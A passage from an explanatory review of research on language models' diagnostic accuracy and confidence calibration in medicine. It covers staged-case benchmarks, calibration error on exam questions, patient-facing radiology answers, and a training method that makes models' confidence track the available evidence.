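*Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* adds that it is difficult to give students clear feedback from such a test. Developers have the same problem, because a low score does not show how far off a model's probabilities are. For a ladder, it is better to ask for a probability before and after the new fact, as Morgan and colleagues did, and to compare both with published rates or a simulation. A panel is most useful when neither published rates nor a simulation exists.

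### Twenty-one models on cases told in stages

In a larger study, *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, along with much older ones. For each case, the models first had to give a *differential diagnosis*, a list of the diseases that could explain the symptoms. They then answered questions about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment in the same conversation.

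The models' failure rate was often above 80% for the differential diagnosis and was lowest for the final diagnosis. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that they named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had complete information.

The questions asked the model to choose every option that applied, and an answer counted as a failure if it included any wrong option or left out any right one. This is a severe standard for a long list. In a hypothetical example, if a model judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right only 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20% of the time, a failure rate of about 80%.

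This explains how the same models could average between 81% and 90% accuracy over all the questions. When Rao and colleagues compared average accuracy by question type, it was 21 points lower for differential diagnosis than for final diagnosis. That is a real weakness, but the failure rates alone make it look much bigger.

The paper's summary measure has a similar effect. The paper plots a model's accuracy on five types of question as a five-sided shape and reports the area as a share of the largest possible area. A model with 88% accuracy on every type therefore scores 0.88², or 0.77. The models scored from 0.64 to 0.78, and much of the gap between those scores and a perfect 1 comes from the squaring.

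Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. The study's failure rates alone can't show this, because a list of possible diagnoses that is too long counts as the same failure as one that is too short, and the study did not include clinicians for comparison.

More importantly for a ladder, the study recorded no probabilities. A wrong list would count as the same failure whether the model gave it 20% or 95% confidence, although the lower confidence would have been much more appropriate. The question also changed between stages, from listing every plausible disease to naming one. Listing them all is harder, so missing information cannot explain the whole difference in accuracy. The result is still a good reason to measure confidence early in a case, because a model as confident in its first list as in its final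 diagnosis would be badly overconfident.

The study is also limited as evidence about current systems because the researchers turned off optional reasoning modes and newer models have since replaced most of those tested. Models that developers advertise as reasoning models did better, averaging 0.76 on the five-sided measure against 0.67 for the rest.

Models don't always do badly at the start of a case. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* also describes a test on real emergency patients at three points in their care. Reviewers judged whether each diagnosis was exactly right or very close, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

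| Stage | OpenAI's o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model's lead over the first physician was largest at triage, where the least information was available. But its success rate was 14 points lower there than in intensive care, so to be well calibrated, its average confidence should have been about 14 points lower too. These figures also measure accuracy, not confidence, so we can't tell from them whether its confidence fell by that much.

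### Confidence on medical questions

Other researchers have measured confidence, mostly on questions that contain all the information needed to answer them. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions, 100 from each of 20 medical specialties. After answering, each model rated its certainty from 0 to 100.

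| Model | Success rate | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 points |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but ranked fifth for calibration, because it was overconfident. Averaged over the models, the calibration error was 4.1 points for questions about skin but 14.1 points for questions about social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. The researchers did not control for difficulty, so harder questions may explain part of this difference.

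Chance may also account for some of the error. With 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model that was right 90% of the time would show an average error of at least about 2.4 points. The researchers also treated a score of 90 as a 90% probability, but the prompt asked for a score between "definitely uncertain" and "definitely certain", so the models may not have used the scale that way.

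Boie and colleagues also suggest that a calibration error of 10 points means at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten. That does not follow, because calibration error counts underconfidence as well. A model that was always right and always reported 90% confidence would have an error of 10 points and no wrong answers.

Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, come closer to testing how models go from general facts to one person. They gave three older models 2,000 simulated patient questions about 200 radiology reports. The models' answers were rated accurate and complete 98% of the time for questions about what medical terms meant, but 82% of the time for questions about how certain the diagnosis was.

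The study also found 131 answers containing clinically significant misinformation. The models had usually rated their confidence in these at 8 out of 10 or higher: 62% of the time for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 94% for GPT-4o mini and every time for Grok. These figures are worrying for patients, who would have no warning of the mistake, but they don't establish poor calibration because they don't show how often the confident answers were wrong. A model that gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence and gets 950 right is perfectly calibrated, even though all 50 of its errors come with high confidence.

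One comparison resembles a test with placebo facts. When the prompt included the patient's age, sex, race and insurance, the odds of an inadequate answer rose by 11%. The effect was only just statistically significant. Age and sex can also be medically relevant, so they are not true placebos.

### Can training make confidence follow the evidence?

Li and colleagues varied the information about each patient and measured confidence at every step. They tested Kimi K2.6 and three sizes of Qwen on the emergency admissions, exam cases and linked-paragraph questions. The three sets differ a lot in difficulty. Across all steps, Qwen3.5-9B was right 81% of the time on the emergency admissions, 50% on the exam cases and 25% on the linked-paragraph questions.

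Before training, Kimi and Qwen3.8-27B were underconfident, while Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on all three sets and Qwen3.5-4B was overconfident only on the exam cases. A fixed correction, such as subtracting 15 points from the reported confidence, would therefore improve some models' calibration and worsen others'.

Li and colleagues then trained the models with a method they call *SuffiCE*. It adjusts a small set of weights added to a copy of the model until the copy's confidence (its probability of choosing to answer now instead of seeking more information) is close to the original model's measured success rate from each evidence state. The original model gives the answers and stays the same.

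On new problems, training reduced a version of the Brier score by 20% to 60% compared with the untrained models. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose by up to 16 percentage points.

The table shows how much of the improvement comes from simpler methods. "Rescaled" is the untrained model with its confidence adjusted to fit known success rates, and "complete cases only" is the model trained only on cases with no missing evidence. The figures are Brier scores for Qwen3.5-9B, so lower is better.

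| Method | Emergency patients | Exam cases | Linked paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.124 | 0.268 | 0.197 |
| Rescaled | 0.110 | 0.134 | 0.099 |
| Trained on complete cases only | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.101 |
| Trained on all evidence states | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.078 |

Rescaling alone gave more than four-fifths of the improvement on the exam cases and the linked paragraphs, because most of the error there was in the general level of confidence. Making confidence respond to the evidence is harder. On the emergency patients, rescaling left the change correlation at about 0.25, while full training raised it to 0.39.

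Training on complete cases did not help with the emergency patients. A model trained this way learns which patients are difficult, but no case in its training data is missing the decisive test. The researchers trained this version for as many steps as the full method, so the difference was not due to less training.

The benefit of the full method is clearest on the linked-paragraph questions. When the last of the three necessary paragraphs was missing, training lowered the model's confidence from 0.71 to 0.16, much closer to its success rate of 0.06. Its confidence stayed low until that paragraph was added. The model had learned to recognise that a link was missing, though nothing in the prompt indicated this.

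Medical evidence is less tidy, and the improvement was smaller. For the newborn with Hirschsprung disease, the figures for Qwen3.5-9B were:

| Evidence shown | Success rate | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 96% | 50% |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The trained model's confidence is clearly different when it has the biopsy. But with only the history it is still 30 points too confident, and adding the X-ray barely changes its confidence. With only ten answers per evidence state, it is uncertain whether the X-ray helped much. Across all four models, the change correlation after training was 0.39 to 0.63 on the medical cases and 0.61 to 0.72 on the linked paragraphs.

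Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on one of the medical sets and tested it on the other. In both directions, its confidence followed changes in success better than the untrained model's did. Its overall level of confidence did not carry over, because it reflected the success rate in training. After training on exam cases, the model's confidence was too low for emergency patients, and its Brier score was worse than the untrained model's (0.167 against 0.124). A hospital might therefore be able to use a model trained elsewhere and correct its overall confidence with a sample of the hospital's own patients, though the study did not test this.

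A model can also learn to predict another model's success. The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B on Kimi's success rates without showing it any of Kimi's answers. On all three sets, Qwen's Brier scores were at least as good as those of Kimi's own trained confidence. Much of what the training teaches may therefore be how hard a case is given the available evidence, rather than a model's special insight into itself.

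The method has practical value. When a model answered only the half of the exam cases in which it was most confident, it was right 65% of the time with untrained confidence and 74% after training. Li and colleagues caution that nobody has tested the method in real clinical care. They also prepared the evidence in advance, so the model never had to decide which test to order. Every medical evidence state included the patient's history, so the results don't show how the trained models would behave if given only a complaint such as "My throat hurts."

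### From written cases to patients

Written cases leave out much of the difficulty of dealing with patients. An article from JMIR, a publisher of digital health journals, points out that most medical tests of AI use cases that clinicians have chosen and tidied up, which can make models look better than they would on ordinary records. These cases also tend to mention only facts that matter, so a model that becomes more confident with every fact, relevant or not, will look more sensible than it is.

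*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that medical models lose accuracy when cases are retold in the patient's own voice. A language model wrote these retellings, and it often added information. Three models checked for additions that could change the diagnosis or treatment. The strictest model judged that all but eight questions had such an addition in at least one of the two more heavily altered versions. To study the effect of wording alone, a tester would have to check that each retelling contains the same facts as the original.

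Most patients also don't volunteer everything a doctor needs. In *AgentClinic*, the source of Li and colleagues' exam cases, the model must question a simulated patient and request tests, in up to 20 exchanges, before giving a diagnosis. The best of 11 older models was right 62% of the time. Three physicians averaged 54%, with very wide variation. A ladder built from the written sections of such a case doesn't test this skill, because it gives the model facts it might never have asked for.

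The most realistic evidence comes from *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), in which an AI system talked with real patients at a primary care clinic. The confidence recorded in the system's reasoning rose as the conversations went on, but higher confidence was not associated with a more accurate diagnosis. The study's main purpose was to test feasibility, so it may have had too few patients to detect a modest link.

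The result still closely resembles Oskamp's finding with the judges who read about Joseph Kidd. In the conversations that ended well, the system was already much more accurate at the first turn, which suggests that the patient's opening description often mattered more than the later questions. A ladder can test this directly by recording the system's probabilities after the first message and again at the end, then checking both against the doctors' eventual diagnosis.
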